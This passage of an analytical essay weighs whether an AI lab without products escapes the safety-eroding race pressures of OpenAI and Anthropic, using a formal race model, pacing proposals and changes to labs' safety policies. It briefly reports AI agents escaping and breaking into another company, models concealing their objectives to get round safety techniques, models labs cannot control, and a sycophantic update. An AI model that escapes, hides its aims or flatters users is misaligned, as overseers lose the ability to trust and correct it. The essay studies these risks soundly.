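The worry about authoritarian powers is a reason for democratic countries to have frontier labs. It is a weaker reason for any particular lab to exist, since the United States would still have OpenAI and Google if Anthropic closed. Anthropic therefore has to justify its existence by being more careful than the other labs, or by making them more careful.

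It also has to assume that somebody will build the system whatever it does, and that one more competitor won't speed things up much. Some invented numbers show how much these assumptions matter. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% if other labs build a system without the careful lab, and 15% if the careful lab joins and improves everyone's habits. But if nobody else would have built the system, joining creates a 15% risk where there was none. Joining then lowers the overall risk only if the chance that others will build it anyway is above 75%. If extra competition cancels most of the benefit, so that joining lowers the risk only from 20% to 19%, that chance has to be above about 94%. (These sums ignore the benefits of AI, which Amodei counts in favour of building it.)

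The assumption that someone will build it looks fairly sound in 2026, because several well-funded labs are trying. The assumption about speed is weaker, and Amodei has more or less abandoned it in the case of a company in the lead.

One LessWrong commenter raised a subtler problem. If ten groups each estimate whether joining the race would do more good than harm, their estimates will differ, partly by chance, and the most optimistic groups will join. A new lab may therefore be better evidence that its founders were optimistic than that another lab was a good idea. Each new lab also gives the next one more reason to believe that someone will build advanced AI anyway.

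Money works in a similar way. Amodei wrote in a January essay that the trillions of dollars at stake in AI are a "trap", and Quartz noted that he was describing a gold rush he was helping to lead. In his reply to the essay, *On the Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz interpreted Amodei's view that others will go ahead regardless as a commitment to racing.

Amodei can reasonably answer that every lab has to make this choice while it has rivals. If Anthropic left the race now, the others would keep their chips and hire many of its staff. This is a better argument for staying than it was for joining, because leaving would not undo the acceleration Anthropic has already caused. But it does little to settle whether the company should keep selling products, because Anthropic could take Claude off the market and continue its research, if it could find the money.

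### What would change Anthropic's mind

In 2023 Anthropic described three possible scenarios. In the optimistic scenario, existing methods are largely enough to make AI safe. In the intermediate one, safety is achievable but takes a great deal of work. In the pessimistic one, nobody can make very advanced AI safe, and Anthropic's job is to prove this and "sound the alarm". An employee wrote on LessWrong that the company's views averaged out to a roughly even spread across the possibilities. The employee called a one-in-three chance of the pessimistic scenario "absolutely terrifying", and said nobody should create a system that might cause a catastrophe without very compelling evidence that it won't.

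A critic in the thread replied that this framework could justify almost anything. Building bigger models would do little harm in an optimistic world, safety research would need them in an intermediate one, and Anthropic would need them to raise the alarm in a pessimistic one. The critic thought this left enough "wiggle room" to conclude that "actually scaling is good" whatever the objection.

Anthropic's reasons for releasing Claude partly support this. In 2023 it was willing to deploy Claude because the model was no longer so far ahead of what the public already had. Another critic in the thread had heard from an employee that the company wanted to be near the front but not at it, to avoid speeding up the race. By 2026 Amodei was arguing that the Race to the Top works best from the lead. Being ahead had gone from a reason to hold back to part of the case for the strategy. The change may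 be justified, since the field looks very different now, but a lab that sold products under both arguments should say what would have led it to stop.

Amodei does respond to evidence. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he favoured limited regulation and wrote that much stronger action would need "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today". By September he was calling for the whole industry to slow down, because of how fast AI was helping to build its successors and because OpenAI's agents had escaped. But he wanted labs to slow down together, without "sacrificing commercial advantage". In 2023, someone on the Effective Altruism Forum asked whether Anthropic would stop if the other leading labs did. Amodei's position partly answers this, since it suggests that Anthropic would slow down with them, but not that it would stop.

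In November he went further and wrote that if Anthropic ever came to believe AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". He could probably keep that promise even if investors objected. Under the share structure in Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the founders will hold 50.1% of the general vote, and a trust with no financial stake in the company can choose most of the directors.

It is less clear that Anthropic would recognise the moment to stop. It warned in 2023 that the worst scenarios might look like the best ones until very powerful systems exist. Nolan reports that in its 2026 filing, Anthropic disclosed that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". If it does, Anthropic could become less likely to find the evidence that would make it stop,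 even as that evidence became more important.

All of this concerns whether to build AI at all. More ordinary evidence could justify a decision to stop selling it. If investors kept a lab at the frontier for years without sales, Anthropic could no longer argue that it needs revenue to cover the cost of frontier research. If rivals copied the safety practices of labs without products as readily as they copied Anthropic's, it would lose much of its argument that selling products helps it set industry standards. If both happened, Anthropic would have few reasons left to sell Claude, though it would still have its reasons for building it.

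## The case that a lab without products is still in the race

Sutskever and Amodei disagree about customers, but each runs a company that is trying to build far more powerful AI than exists today. People who fear developing such AI at all care much more about this than about what either company sells. They think a lab that gives up its products has left the product race but is still in the capability race, and that only an agreement between labs, a law or a halt to development could end the capability race.

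### Those who would stop SSI too

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that has worked on the dangers of superintelligence since the 2000s, wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence worldwide. Two of its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They chose the word "builds" deliberately, because they think nobody knows how to give a superintelligence aims that people could live with. It therefore makes little difference to them whether the builder means well or has customers. If they are right, SSI's plan would fail before the company had to decide whether to release anything.

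The Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has gathered more than 50,000 signatures for a similar demand. The signatories want to prohibit "the development of superintelligence" until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". They include five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*. The ban would apply to SSI, which exists to develop superintelligence. SSI would also struggle to get the ban lifted, because scientists can't reach a consensus on research they haven't seen.

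### What Sutskever signed

"Pacing the Frontier", the July 2026 statement by AI company employees, is much milder. Its signatories ask for the ability to slow down if the world ever needs to, not for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out. They worry that AI will take over AI research and speed it up beyond anyone's control, while competition keeps every lab from slowing down alone. OpenAI endorsed the statement as a company, as Mowshowitz reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, though it expected the need for pacing to arise "at some point in the future".

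Sutskever signed it too. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) listed him among 1,324 signatories at the start of August. Sutskever had founded SSI to be insulated from competitive pressure, yet the statement makes no exception for labs without customers. He may have been thinking of the other labs, since he expects several superintelligences to arrive at about the same time and has good reason to want his rivals to be able to slow down. Still, signing it would be odd for someone who believes that giving up products is enough.

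In September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws went further than the employees had. In a statement on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), they called coordinated pacing "likely the only" way to prevent a catastrophe and asked the labs to work together on it.

### A model of the race

This reasoning is older than any of these labs. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models it as a game in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.

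The winner's AI then works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, meaning how much the team minds losing to a careful rival. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's safe AI would be as bad as a disaster.

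Suppose that every team knows how capable the others are, and that the leader is ahead of the next team by a lead of *d*. The leader can then afford a safety level of *d* divided by *e*, or 1 if the division gives more than 1. The reason lies in the choice facing the runner-up:

- To overtake a leader with safety *s*, it has to cut its own safety to just under *s* − *d*. Its expected payoff from winning is then about *s* − *d*.
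- If it stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability *s*, and the runner-up gets *s* × (1 − *e*).
- It has no reason to overtake as long as *s* − *d* is no larger than *s* × (1 − *e*), which comes to the same thing as *s* being no larger than *d*/*e*.

If the leader is any more careful than that, the runner-up does better by taking the risk and winning.

Take three labs, A, B and C, with capabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 and an enmity of 0.5. A leads B by 0.3, so it picks a safety level of 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6. B could beat it only with a safety level below 0.3, and would expect to gain no more from that than the 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 it gets by losing. The same rule gives the outcome when one of the labs behaves differently:

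| What changes | Winner | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A | 0.6 | 40% |
| C withdraws | A | 0.6 | 40% |
| B withdraws | A | 0.8 | 20% |
| A withdraws | B | 0.2 | 80% |
| A stays in but insists on full safety | B | 0.2 | 80% |

When A insists on full safety, its score falls to −0.1, leaving B and C to compete for first place. B leads C by only 0.1, so it can stay ahead with a safety level of at most 0.2. A's choice has therefore doubled the chance of disaster. A could have insisted on full safety and still won only if its lead had been at least *e*, which is 0.5 here.

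None of the quantities in this model depends on whether a lab has customers. SSI would be a team like any other, and selling nothing would not change its capability or safety level. Even a full withdrawal from research would help only if SSI were in B's position. Withdrawing would do nothing if SSI is far behind and would make things worse if it is in front.

Lower enmity would offer a way out that the capabilities don't. If *e* fell from 0.5 to 0.3, A could choose full safety and still win, because losing would no longer bother B enough to make it gamble. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could build trust, share discoveries, agree on common aims or merge. All of these involve dealing with rivals, which a lab can do with or without a product.

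### What the model leaves out

The model doesn't include revenue. In a real race, B might sell its AI, buy more chips with the money and raise its capability from 0.6 to 0.7. A's lead would shrink to 0.2, and A would have to lower its safety level to 0.4.

The model also leaves out Sutskever's claim that a lab does better research without products. In the model, that advantage would improve safety only if the lab that had it were already ahead. If it were worth an extra 0.1 to SSI, and SSI were in A's place, SSI could use the larger lead to raise its safety level from 0.6 to 0.8. In B's place, SSI would put the same pressure on A as a rival with a successful product.

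The model also leaves out learning from use. It assumes a team can become safer only by slowing down, so finding faults through users does not make a lab safer. The model would also need rebuilding if Sutskever is right that one discovery about generalisation could make AI both safer and more capable, because a team could then become safer without slowing down.

Perhaps the model's most doubtful assumption is that only the first system matters, so losing teams do no harm however careless they were. If several superintelligences arrive around the same time, as Sutskever expects, the safety of the second and third matters too, and a careful lab can reduce the risk even if it comes second.

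So the model doesn't prove that SSI is racing. But if labs cut corners because they fear losing to a rival, giving up customers doesn't remove that fear. SSI's defenders therefore have to argue either that the daily demands of the market are what make labs cut corners, or that SSI would keep to its standards even if it saw another lab about to win. SSI could do that with a clear conscience, but in the worked example the world would get B's system.

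### Whether secrecy helps

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information makes the race more dangerous. By their formulas, three labs with an enmity of 0.5 and random capabilities between 0 and 1 face a 33% risk of disaster if no lab knows even its own capability. The risk rises to 53% if everyone's capability is public, and to 63% if each lab knows only its own. With greater enmity, however, it can be safer for labs to know only their own capability than for all capabilities to be public.

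That may not be a defence of SSI's silence, because SSI's situation is different from all three. Its rivals release models that anyone can test, so SSI knows roughly how advanced they are, while they know almost nothing about SSI. Adding a secretive fourth lab, D, to the worked example gives some idea of what might happen.

Suppose D has a capability of 0.5, but A fears it is 0.8. A thinks its lead is only 0.1 and cuts its safety from 0.6 to 0.2. D was never a threat, but its secrecy has made rivals assume the worst and take more risk. The August 2026 rumours about SSI suggest how easily this could happen.

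Suppose D really is at 0.8 and nobody suspects it. A keeps its safety level at 0.6, and D can win with a safety level of just under 0.5. If A had known about D, it would have won with a safety level of 0.2, so secrecy cuts the chance of disaster from 80% to about 50%. Whether secrecy helps depends on what rivals assume, and SSI can't control that without giving up some of its secrecy.

A better defence of secrecy is that it gives rivals nothing to copy. If A, the leader, published a discovery that lifted B from 0.6 to 0.8, A's lead would fall to 0.1 and its safety to 0.2. SSI avoids this by refusing to discuss its ideas. But Armstrong and colleagues add in a footnote that secrecy makes it harder for teams to build the trust they need to reach an agreement. A lab can keep its algorithms private and still let outsiders check how powerful its systems are and what precautions it takes. SSI can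 evidently show outsiders its work when it has a reason to, since it let Nvidia look at its research before Nvidia invested.

### Models that never leave the lab

In the Oxford model, capability is fixed before the race starts, but real labs can raise theirs during the race by using their existing AI to help build the next one. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. He and others call this recursive self-improvement.

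Suppose a lab takes 12 months to build a model without AI's help, and each new model makes its research one and a half times as fast as before. The second model takes 8 months, the third a little over 5, and the fourth about three and a half. The lab builds all four in 29 months instead of 48, and it would do so even if nobody outside the lab used them.

These numbers are invented, and the real speed-up is hard to estimate. A model that writes 80% of a lab's code doesn't make the lab five times as fast, because experiments still take time to run and somebody has to decide which are worth running. Amodei can see the acceleration from the inside, but he also cites it as a reason for the policies he wants.

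A lab that ships nothing may rely more than its rivals on using its models internally. Anthropic can both sell a new model and use it for research, while SSI can benefit from a model only by using it. SSI also has no customers competing with its researchers for chips. If rivals believe SSI's models are speeding up its research, even without seeing those models, they have a reason to use their own strongest models in the same way, perhaps before they have finished testing them.

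The companies with products may be moving in SSI's direction. In November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported, based on more than two dozen sources, that staff at both companies feared their strongest models might never be safe to release. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, offer narrower products with limited access, or stop training stronger models, according to a summary of that report, *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models* (Faisal, 2026).

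Keeping such models internal would put OpenAI and Anthropic roughly where SSI is now, at least for their best systems. The sources described models that the labs found difficult, and in some cases impossible, to control even during internal testing. If researchers use a model like that to build its successor, a system they can't fully control helps design a stronger one, even though keeping it internal might look like restraint from outside. Of the options being considered, only ending training avoids this.

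### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI's founders worried that the last stage of work on artificial general intelligence (AGI) would turn into a race with no time for precautions. They defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Because of that worry, the 2018 OpenAI Charter promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years.

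In the worked example, this would mean B joining A. Even if B's staff added nothing to A's capability, A's lead over its nearest remaining rival would grow from 0.3 to 0.4. A's safety level would rise to 0.8, halving the chance of disaster. Armstrong and colleagues thought encouraging groups to merge was the most helpful way to reduce the number of competitors.

OpenAI once took the clause seriously enough to list it in *Planning for AGI and beyond* among the ways it had arranged its own incentives, next to its cap on investors' returns. Its new statement of April 2026, *Our Principles*, doesn't mention stepping aside, as Desmarais (2026) noticed in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*. The company instead expects periods when it will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". That could be a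 broader promise, since it might involve everyone stopping together, but it has no trigger and doesn't require OpenAI to give up its place in the race. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, so the company seems to have left the old promise in place without repeating it.

SSI would be an obvious candidate for this help, but OpenAI would have to judge whether SSI shared its values, took enough care and was likely to succeed within two years. SSI publishes nothing OpenAI could use to judge any of these. The clause also works best when there is one clear front-runner. If several labs are close together and each thinks it is the careful one, each can read the promise as a reason for the others to stop.

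### Slowing everyone by law

Amodei wants to slow the capability race without stopping it. After OpenAI's agents escaped in July, he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of similar but more capable agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

His September plan had three steps. Labs would let embedded evaluators work inside them, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian states. The other companies were already receptive. Three days earlier, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) had reported that OpenAI wanted a slowdown. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), the four biggest labs all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on the day of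 the essay.

At the end of the month, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary White House accord on AI safety practices (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). SSI did not sign, but its investor did. By early December there had been no new laws and no real enforcement, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

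In November Amodei therefore outlined a law for frontier labs. It would require risk assessments, independent audits and embedded evaluators, and give the government power to block training as well as releases. It would also make a lab wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Anthropic has already imposed a 14-day wait on itself, Parekh (2026) reports in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, and has delayed the start of its next model's main training by at least six weeks.

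If each new model makes research one and a half times as fast, a lab that keeps using the old model during the wait loses a third of the waiting period. That is 20 to 30 days per model under the proposed law and less than 5 under Anthropic's rule. If a new model made research ten times as fast, the lab would lose nine-tenths of the wait. So at today's pace the wait would do little except give evaluators time to examine a model before it helps build another, but it would slow labs more if self-improvement sped up sharply.

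A rule that made labs wait before using a new model internally would apply even to a lab with no products. Amodei noted in his November essay that Anthropic had long supported risk assessments for "commercially released models", but a rule limited to those models would not apply to SSI. The wait might burden SSI more than Anthropic, which could keep selling its new model in the meantime. On the other hand, SSI would have no customers asking for the next model. If its founders are right about the benefits of insulation from commercial pressure, SSI should find it easier than any other lab to adopt such a wait without a law.

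VandeHei and Allen quote David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, who called the plan "regulatory capture" because big labs can absorb the fixed costs of compliance and makers of small custom models can't. Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself at all. He describes the present race as one for market share and investors' cash, and by that description SSI is still competing for the cash, though not for market share. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic is racing towards both better safety practices and superintelligence, and encourages its rivals to do the same. He thinks Anthropic could set an example from second place and that its safety standards are still "woefully inadequate".

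Amodei still calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" because of AI's benefits, the threat from authoritarian states, and his belief that people can build AI safely. That belief probably matters most, and supporters of a halt reject it outright. If careful work can make superintelligence safe, then gaining an extra year or two for that work is sensible and a ban gives up a great deal. If nobody knows how to make it safe, a slower race ends the same way as a faster one. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts his optimism without arguing for it, and the case for pacing doesn't provide that argument either.

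Amodei's point about feasibility is weaker than it looks, because a global slowdown would need much of the same monitoring as a halt. Each government would have to know what the other's labs were training. A halt might even be easier to check, since inspectors would only have to establish whether a large training run was under way, not how capable the model was or what its makers were using it for. Getting governments to agree to a halt would be far harder. So far the United States and China have only taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

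Either kind of agreement would be easiest to enforce against labs that need enormous numbers of chips, which are hard to hide. A lab that found a route to superintelligence that needed far fewer chips could escape detection, and in 2024 SSI seemed to be betting on finding one. Its plan to multiply its compute tenfold suggests that inspectors would be able to detect even SSI.

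## Whether commercial competition has weakened safety practice

SSI's founders believe customers make a lab less careful. If they are right, labs with customers should show signs of it. Since 2024, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have between them rushed tests, published a safety report late and loosened written promises. But a lab can do any of these things for reasons that have little to do with customers, and critics often blame "competition" without saying what the labs were competing for.

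### Tests that had to fit a launch date

The best-documented case is OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o in May 2024. OpenAI had recently adopted a protocol for testing whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, and GPT-4o was the first major opportunity to use it. According to a Washington Post story that the Sun Journal carried that summer, the company's leaders set a launch date and testers squeezed the evaluations into a single week despite complaints from employees. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began. "We basically failed at the process," one of the Post's three anonymous sources said.

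A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, which ran the tests, said a week had been enough to complete them, but conceded that the timing was "squeezed" and said the team was rethinking its approach. He also said that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of the model that the team had already tested. A spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners, and even the employees who complained had expected the model to pass. The episode is therefore good evidence that the launch date determined how long the testing took, but it does little to show that OpenAI released something dangerous.

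Leike complained about "shiny products" when he resigned, days after the launch. William Saunders, a research engineer who had left OpenAI that February, described "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet a product's shipping date. These statements are the most direct support for SSI's premise, because both men blamed products, and a lab without products has no shipping dates. Neither statement explains why OpenAI was in a hurry. Sutskever probably didn't see the GPT-4o tests up close, because he had been absent from the company since Altman returned the previous November.

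In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that short safety tests had become normal at OpenAI. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) says testing time fell from months to days. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) says the newspaper spoke to eight people and reported that testing had become less thorough and had fewer resources. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* adds that testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023, and quotes a current tester who called the new approach "reckless". All three articles rest on the same Financial Times story, so they count as one piece of evidence.

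Changes in how OpenAI develops and tests its models also complicate the comparison with GPT-4. Four days after the story appeared, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) said that the company could now improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and that it had built automated tests to keep up. A small update to a model that testers already know shouldn't need six months of testing, and automated tests take less time than human ones. But this doesn't answer the complaint that testing had become less thorough, and the faster releases may themselves be a result of competition for customers. City AM links the shorter tests to OpenAI's race with Google, Meta and xAI, which is a reasonable inference about motive, but OpenAI's own explanation was technical.

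Google DeepMind's lapse that spring was in disclosure. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* (2025), an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that Google DeepMind published no safety report on its flagship model for weeks, and that its first report had little detail. The lab may have done the tests and been slow to write them up, but a report published after launch comes too late for outsiders to object beforehand. The article treats the lapse as corner-cutting by a company in a race, which is again an inference.

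### OpenAI's clause on rivals

In the same April 2025 update to its safety framework, OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that this statement drew criticism.

The full text of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets conditions. OpenAI must first confirm that a rival really has such a system, judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. It must also stay more protective than the rival, "in order to avoid a race to the bottom on safety".

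Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99 of every 100 dangerous requests, and a rival releases an equally capable model that stops only 50. OpenAI could drop to 60 and still be more protective. It could argue that this adds little risk, because anyone it turns away can go to the rival. Every other careful lab could make the same argument, and each would end up just above the least careful one. OpenAI's conditions prevent it from dropping to the level of the least careful lab, but how far it and the others may drop depends roughly on how weak that lab's safeguards are.

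OpenAI says it included the clause because its safeguards would achieve less once a rival had none. OpenAI doesn't mention losing customers, though a company might well lose some if its model refuses more requests than a rival's. The clause also covers a rival that develops a dangerous system without releasing it, which suggests that OpenAI was concerned with more than the product market.

### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

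Anthropic is the clearest case of a lab loosening a safety commitment and citing its competitors as a reason. In September 2023 it adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, which it described as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before the rewrite, worked by thresholds. For example, once a model could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree to make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to protect it with a stricter set of safeguards called ASL-3. If it couldn't do so immediately, it had to take these steps:

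1. Find a stopgap that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some of the model's answers.
2. If no stopgap was good enough, withdraw the model and put a weaker one in its place, or delete the model's weights if the problem was security against theft.
3. Train nothing as capable as that model until the security safeguards were in place, pausing a training run if necessary.

Anthropic expected to need the harsher measures rarely, and it included an exception in a footnote. If another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards, and this put the world at serious risk, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". It would then have to acknowledge how dangerous AI had become and press the US government to act. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund found that the 2023 policy had reserved this exception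 for an "extreme emergency" and that Anthropic broadened it in the second version. That version took effect in October 2024, six months before OpenAI adopted its own clause about rivals without equivalent safeguards.

Anthropic's rewritten *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep its ASL-3 protections, publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and set itself nonbinding public goals. Security strong enough to stop governments from stealing a model is now one of its recommendations to the industry, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

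It still promises to delay development and release in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, which in February meant one that could roughly double the pace of AI progress.

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It will stop waiting if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
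- If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will match their precautions, and delay until it can.

If Anthropic and two rivals were within weeks of each other and one rival was careless, Anthropic's policy would not commit it to delay, because it would have no clear lead and couldn't say that every competitor was careful. A close race with a careless rival is where people worry most about labs cutting corners. The policy fits the formal model of the race, in which a leader has less room for caution as its lead shrinks.

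Anthropic has since softened this a little. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause in any circumstances. By July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* said the company would "strongly consider pausing" even where neither promise applied. No particular event would oblige Anthropic to act on this statement of intent.

### Why Anthropic changed it

Anthropic said it loosened its promise because of a "collective action problem". It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. It added that "this situation has not yet arisen", so it acted because it expected the race to get worse, before any rival had forced it to choose.

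Anthropic (2026) also said in its announcement that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that a single company might find the highest safeguards impossible. An executive told TIME more bluntly that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

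Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, puts less weight on the race. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), he says he had pushed for the change for about a year, mainly to fix flaws in the policy's design. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of passing the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect the company's models from state-backed attackers by then without a pause, perhaps for years, or something with a similar effect, such as deploying the models only in very limited settings. He didn't think slowing down like this made sense while other labs carried on. He wants policies that achieve the most risk reduction "per unit of business pain".

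The option of very limited deployment supports SSI's case better than anything Leike wrote. A lab that ships nothing already keeps its models in very limited settings, with no public users trying to break its safeguards and no need to put copies on partners' platforms. Having products therefore made Anthropic's old promise harder to keep. SSI would still have to protect its weights from foreign spies, and it would lose its place in the capability race just as surely as Anthropic if it paused for several years.

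The timing of the change was awkward. According to its published version history, Anthropic judged on February 10 that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not yet do the job of an entry-level AI researcher, but admitted that this ability was getting harder to rule out. Under the old policy, if a model crossed this threshold, Anthropic would have had to make a case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own aims. Two weeks later, the new policy replaced the threshold with a higher one and dropped the obligation. In Anthropic's favour, it had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, though the old policy didn't yet require one. Williams and Freund also report that Anthropic argued the old rules gave it a reason not to admit when a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could mean very costly safeguards or a pause. That is a fair criticism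 of the old policy, but it also means that Anthropic didn't trust itself to apply the policy honestly under pressure.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's February revision of the policy as abandoning many commitments, including a commitment not to proceed when that would be dangerous. Karnofsky replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy, but accepts that the company is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. Williams and Freund think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They are less alarmed than some, partly because they never thought the company was likely to pause. The revision weakened a promise about future models, and they stress that Anthropic has not lowered any safeguard already in place.

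### When labs have accepted a cost

Commercial pressure has not always kept AI labs from pausing for safety. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had paused some of its training for two weeks, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). This was the first time it had paused any of its development over safety. OpenAI had found that an unreleased model called Astra posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, and its framework committed it to pausing at that level while it worked on safeguards. The company told reporters that its new precautions were not a direct reaction to its agents' break-in at the AI company Hugging Face, though the incident had added urgency.

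eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* points out that this fell well short of a freeze. Two weeks is about a sixth of the three months that Google needed to overtake GPT-5's base model, so it was a real cost but a bearable one. The pause still counts against the idea that a company with customers will always find a way around its own rules. OpenAI had written down a threshold, reached it at a time of intense competition, and stopped.

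Anthropic had taken on a longer-lasting burden in May 2025, when it turned on its ASL-3 protections. It had no proof that its model was dangerous, but its tests could no longer show that the risk was low. The protections include classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and answers for help with weapons. They sometimes block harmless requests, and Karnofsky says the resulting work includes handling customers' complaints and requests for exemptions. He believes that Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to misuse without something like the policy. Customers did have some influence on the policy itself. In another footnote to the 2025 version, Anthropic says that when several stopgaps are safe enough, it will choose those that "minimize changes to customer experience". This is probably the most benign form commercial pressure can take, because it affects only the choice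 among options that are already safe enough.

Disclosure has improved in some ways too. Anthropic's new risk reports must cover unreleased models that pose significantly greater risks than its public ones, and at least 200 employees can read an unredacted version. Anthropic and OpenAI have both let in outside evaluators. But Williams and Freund compare Anthropic's arrangement to grading its own homework, because the company still writes the risk reports itself and its policy requires outside review only in narrow circumstances.

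Customers can also push a lab to be more careful, at least about faults they can see. In the spring of 2025 OpenAI rolled back an update that had made GPT-4o agree with almost anything a user told it. A business that uses a model to write software or answer its own customers has a strong reason to want one that follows instructions reliably. It has much less reason to care whether the model would help a stranger make a weapon, and safeguards against that can block some of its own requests. Demand for reliability therefore probably improves everyday products but does little to prevent catastrophes.

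Altman said in September 2026 that safety, not business pressure, must set the pace of AI development. That is welcome from someone whose company compressed its testing in 2024, but OpenAI's two-week pause is better evidence of what it will do than his view of what should happen.

It is hard to draw an overall conclusion from these cases because they become public in different ways. Journalists hear about rushed tests from unhappy employees, while companies announce their own pauses. A proper comparison would follow several labs for years, measure how much testing each model got relative to what it could do, and check whether testing shrank most at the labs under the greatest commercial pressure. GPT-4's six months of testing can't be compared directly with GPT-4o's one week, because the week was for a new protocol that didn't exist when OpenAI tested GPT-4.

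### Customers, investors and fear of a rival

A lab can become less careful under pressure from customers who want better models soon, from investors who want growth, or from its own fear that a rival will reach powerful AI first. A lab that sells nothing escapes only the pressure from customers. The table gives the most likely source of pressure in four of the cases.

| Change | Explanation on record | Likely pressure | Would it affect a lab with no products? |
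|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI tests GPT-4o in a week (2024) | A fixed launch date | Customers, perhaps investors | Not in this form |
| OpenAI cuts testing from months to days (2025) | More frequent updates, automated tests | Customers, perhaps investors | Not in this form |
| OpenAI adds its clause on rivals (2025) | A rival's unsafe system would make its own safeguards less useful | Rivals, perhaps customers | Partly |
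| Anthropic drops its promise to pause (2026) | Pausing alone would let less careful labs set the pace | Fear of a rival, with some cost to its business | Yes |

SSI's premise is strongest for testing, because nobody at SSI has to finish tests in time for a launch date. It is weakest for promises about dangerous future systems, where both OpenAI and Anthropic wrote about what other developers might do. Those promises probably matter more, because they are supposed to hold when a model is powerful enough to cause a catastrophe.

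It is hard to tell from outside whether a lab is responding to pressure from customers or from investors. A launch wins customers and also shows investors that the lab is making progress, so OpenAI could have hurried GPT-4o for either reason. SSI has investors too, and they could come to want a demonstration as much as customers want a product.

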